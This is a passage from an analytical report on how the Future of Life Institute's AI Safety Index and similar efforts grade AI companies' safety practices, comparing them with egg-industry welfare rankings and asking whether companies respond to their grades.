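| Anthropic's hold on releases | Hold back new frontier models | None | "Improved" filters |
| OpenAI's proposed limits | Show safeguards before passing each limit | Depends on other companies | Perplexity |

The companies had attached similar conditions to their earlier statements about pausing. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute found that every such call depended on several companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time under terms everyone could verify. None of the companies offered to stop first or said what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who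 would decide.

Anthropic's training delay is an exception, because the company began it without waiting for anyone else. It is also the only November promise with a known due date. Outsiders can't see when a training run begins, but the METR staff who now work inside Anthropic may be able to find out, and could then report whether the company kept to the delay.

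## The AI Safety Index: ranking companies by grades

The AI Safety Index is the nearest AI equivalent of the egg rankings. The Future of Life Institute publishes it about twice a year, grading leading AI companies from A+ to F. No company has yet earned an overall grade above C+.

The index is meant to work much as the egg rankings do. The Future of Life Institute wants to make safety practices visible and comparable, "creating reputational pressure to meet higher standards". But there is no evidence that it took the idea from animal groups. *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), the first edition, lists the projects that inspired it, all of them about AI, and the July 2026 edition has a similar list. The institute probably arrived at the idea independently, since people were ranking universities and hospitals long before anyone ranked egg buyers.

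The July 2026 edition is the fourth. It was still the newest edition listed on the Future of Life Institute's home page at the start of December.

### From 37 indicators to one letter

The institute's staff collect the evidence, and outside experts assign the grades. For the July 2026 edition, the staff chose nine companies, mostly for the strength of their models, and made sure to include at least one each from North America, Europe and Asia. They gathered evidence until 3 June on 37 indicators in six categories: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. "Existential safety" covers a company's plans for keeping control of AI that matches or exceeds human ability.

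Most of the evidence is public, such as company documents, test results and news reports. The staff also emailed each company a 35-question survey about things companies seldom publish, such as how they protect whistleblowers and their ties to outside testers.

Seven reviewers then graded the companies without pay. They include Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Sneha Revanur, who founded the advocacy group Encode. Each reviewer gives a company one letter per category, but only in categories they know well, and decides how much weight each indicator deserves. The institute converts the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and averages them:

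*overall score = sum of the six category averages ÷ 6*

The institute then converts the score back into a letter, apparently by rounding down. Anthropic's 2.66 became a C+, which starts at 2.3, although a B- starts at 2.7. xAI's 0.65 became an F, just below the 0.7 needed for a D-. The institute lists OpenAI's 2.28 as a C in its table but as a C+ in its text.

| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
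|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C (2.13) | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | D+ (1.32) | C (2.10) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | D+ (1.55) | C- (1.76) | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | F (0.65) | D (1.06) | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | D (1.11) | F (0.62) | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | Not graded | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | D- (0.75) | D (1.23) | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
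| DeepSeek | Not graded | F (0.37) | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | Not graded | Not graded | Not graded | F (0.33) |

The top three companies improved a good deal in the first year and have changed little since. OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C in July 2026, but its score dropped by only 0.03 points, which is too small to be meaningful.

Some larger changes are also hard to interpret. DeepSeek's score nearly tripled between July and December 2025, then more than halved by July 2026, though the company had no safety framework at any point. The index itself also changed between the last two editions, when two reviewers left, one joined, and the institute added indicators for major safety incidents and military work. The four editions used 42, 33, 35 and 37 indicators.

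xAI's fall has clearer causes. Reviewers cited reports that people had used its Grok model to make sexualised images on a large scale, including images of minors, and found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. Meta rose to fourth place after publishing a more detailed framework and doing more testing.

### A share of eggs and a matter of judgement

Grading an AI company requires more judgment than calculating a caterer's cage-free share, which will be the same for anyone using the same invoices. Reviewers with the same evidence about an AI company can reasonably give it different grades, because they have to decide how much a whistleblowing policy matters compared with testing whether its models can help someone make biological weapons.

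The ranking depends heavily on such choices. Meta is fourth overall, but on current harms alone it gets a D-minus, behind Z.ai and Alibaba. On existential safety alone, six of the nine companies fail and none gets above a D-plus, so a reader who cares only about catastrophe would see little reason to distinguish Meta from Mistral.

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are true. It doesn't grade how well companies protect their model weights from theft, because companies rarely disclose enough about it. Egg campaigners also take many companies at their word, but they know what an auditor would have to count.

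Disputes about grades are hard to settle, as Mistral's complaint shows. The company, which came last, told Axios that the index penalises open models like its own, whose weights anyone can download. It also argued that letting a few companies decide "behind closed doors" what is safe for everyone is a risk, and that open models are a check on their power.

Mistral has a point about some of the criteria. One indicator covers whether a company prevents customers from removing a model's safeguards by training it further, but preventing this is very hard once customers have the weights. In 2024 reviewers criticised Meta for publishing weights at all, and in December 2025 the Future of Life Institute advised Meta to be more cautious about publishing them.

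But this doesn't explain why Mistral came last. The indicator about further training is one of nine in the current harms section. If all nine counted equally, an A on it instead of an F would add about 0.07 to Mistral's overall score, bringing it to 0.40, still below DeepSeek's 0.47. Alibaba and Z.ai have also released the weights of many models, and both did better. The institute's main advice to Mistral was to publish a safety framework, which a company with open models can do as easily as any other.

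Open-weight models also did badly in a newer comparison. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reported on 2 December that they fared worst in a tracker of how leading models behave as autonomous agents. Mistral could reply that its customers add their own controls, so a test of the model alone misses part of the system. Whether Mistral should be responsible when customers don't add them is a policy question that no test of the model can answer. Egg companies also argue about definitions, including over credits, but once both sides accept a definition, invoices show whether a company has met it.

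### The panel's views

Critics can also object that the institute and several of its reviewers were already alarmed about AI before they saw any evidence. The institute says it chose reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, but someone with no financial stake in a company can still have strong opinions about it.

If alarmed reviewers marked every company down equally, the grades would be too low but the order would still be useful. But some indicators could bias the order, such as the one that measures whether a company's leaders publicly acknowledge catastrophic risks. Reviewers criticised Mistral's leaders for downplaying these risks. If those leaders turned out to be right, the index would have penalised the company for a correct opinion.

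Another indicator records whether a company has endorsed the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban on developing AI far more capable than people until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be controlled. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), a press release from the institute, lists the statement among the institute's projects. An AI company can lose marks for saying that it disagrees with the proposed ban, however well it tests its models, whereas an egg company can reach the top of *Fair and Fowl* while privately thinking that cages are fine.

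Endorsing the statement is one of only ten indicators under information sharing, so it probably has little effect on most grades. Readers can't check, because the institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential. If it published them without names, readers could see how much the reviewers disagreed and whether one or two of them had decided a company's rank. A simpler option would be for the institute to drop the indicator and still report which companies had endorsed the statement.

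### Do companies respond to their grades?

Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that its survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions", but he didn't name a company or a decision that had changed. He also pointed out that more than half the companies had answered the latest survey, after little or no interest at first, and said this showed that they cared.

Participation has grown since 2024, when two of six companies, xAI and Zhipu, answered the Future of Life Institute's questions. That year Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta only referred the institute to published material, and OpenAI declined to take part. In July 2025 three of seven companies responded, including OpenAI (Future of Life Institute, 2025). Five of eight responded in December, and five of nine in July 2026, when Meta answered for the first time but xAI stopped.

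The survey also became much easier to answer, going from 85 questions in 2024 to about 35 since. Companies also get credit for answering. In 2024 the institute lowered a company's transparency grade by one step if it didn't engage, and answering is still an indicator. If reviewers had weighted the ten information-sharing indicators equally and given xAI an A instead of an F for answering in July 2026, its overall score would have risen from 0.65 to about 0.72, enough to turn its F into a D-minus. More answers therefore show that companies would like a better grade, or at least find the survey worth a few hours' work, but not that any company made its models safer.

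The Future of Life Institute's advice to individual companies is a better test, because anyone can check whether the companies followed it. In July 2025 the institute urged Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI to publish their full whistleblowing policies. By December, Anthropic had shared details of its policy through the survey and promised to publish it. By June 2026 Anthropic had published its policy, but the other three companies had not published theirs.

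Anthropic's response is the clearest sign that the index has had some influence, but a California law protecting whistleblowers at AI companies, which took effect in January 2026, could also have prompted it. OpenAI had published its own whistleblowing policy earlier. The Future of Life Institute's July 2025 press release, *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review*, lists that policy among the reasons OpenAI overtook Google, but OpenAI probably published it because the press had revealed that the company restricted what departing employees could say.

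Companies have largely ignored the more demanding advice. In July 2025 the institute told Zhipu to publish the framework it had promised in Seoul, and the company still hadn't done so a year later. The institute also asked every company for a concrete plan, however imperfect, to control the superhuman AI it hoped to build. In July 2026 reviewers found "no explicit safety strategy" even at the three leading companies. Four companies weakened their promises to pause while the institute was grading them, so the prospect of a lower grade did not stop them.

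The dates of policy changes could provide stronger evidence. If companies care about their grades, they should publish more policies in the weeks before the institute stops collecting evidence than in the weeks after. Researchers could also compare graded companies with Amazon and Microsoft, which publish safety frameworks but aren't in the index. If graded companies adopted the institute's recommended measures sooner than those two did, but were no quicker to adopt other measures that cost about as much, the index would be a likely cause. Nine companies are too few for a precise estimate, so minutes or emails in which managers discussed a grade before changing a policy would be especially valuable.

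The grades may have more effect on lawmakers. Unlike The Humane League, which campaigns against companies at the bottom of its rankings, the institute mainly uses low grades to argue for regulation. Tegmark said in July 2025 that the results showed self-regulation "simply isn't working" and that binding safety standards were the only solution. In February 2026 the institute launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI safety laws. Low grades help that campaign, so the institute has a reason to prefer them, just as the Open Wing Alliance has a reason to prefer a high fulfilment rate.

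### SaferAI and AI Lab Watch

SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in risk management, rates only companies' published safety frameworks. It looks at how a company identifies risks, sets measurable thresholds for them, reduces them, and decides who is responsible. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026.

AI Lab Watch covers more of what companies do to prevent catastrophes, but one person, Zach Stein-Perlman, runs it. He last updated it in September 2025, along with a companion site that examines companies' claims about the safety of particular models. A ranking that depends on one person can easily go out of date, and an old grade puts little pressure on a company that has since released several new models.

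The graders share material but have not formed a coalition. SaferAI released its July 2025 ratings on the same day as the index, which included SaferAI's framework grades. For the 2026 edition, SaferAI supplied indicators and evidence, but the institute's reviewers did the scoring. The institute also used AI Lab Watch's record of companies' safety research and added newer work. Because of this sharing, low marks from two of the graders are weaker evidence against a company than they would be if the graders had worked independently.

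They have no common demand like the Open Wing Alliance's, and they don't divide companies among themselves or campaign together against the worst ones. Each uses its own criteria, as does The Midas Project in its Seoul tracker. A company that wants to improve its standing with all of them therefore has to work through several lists of recommendations. Companies can also quote their most favorable grade instead of improving.
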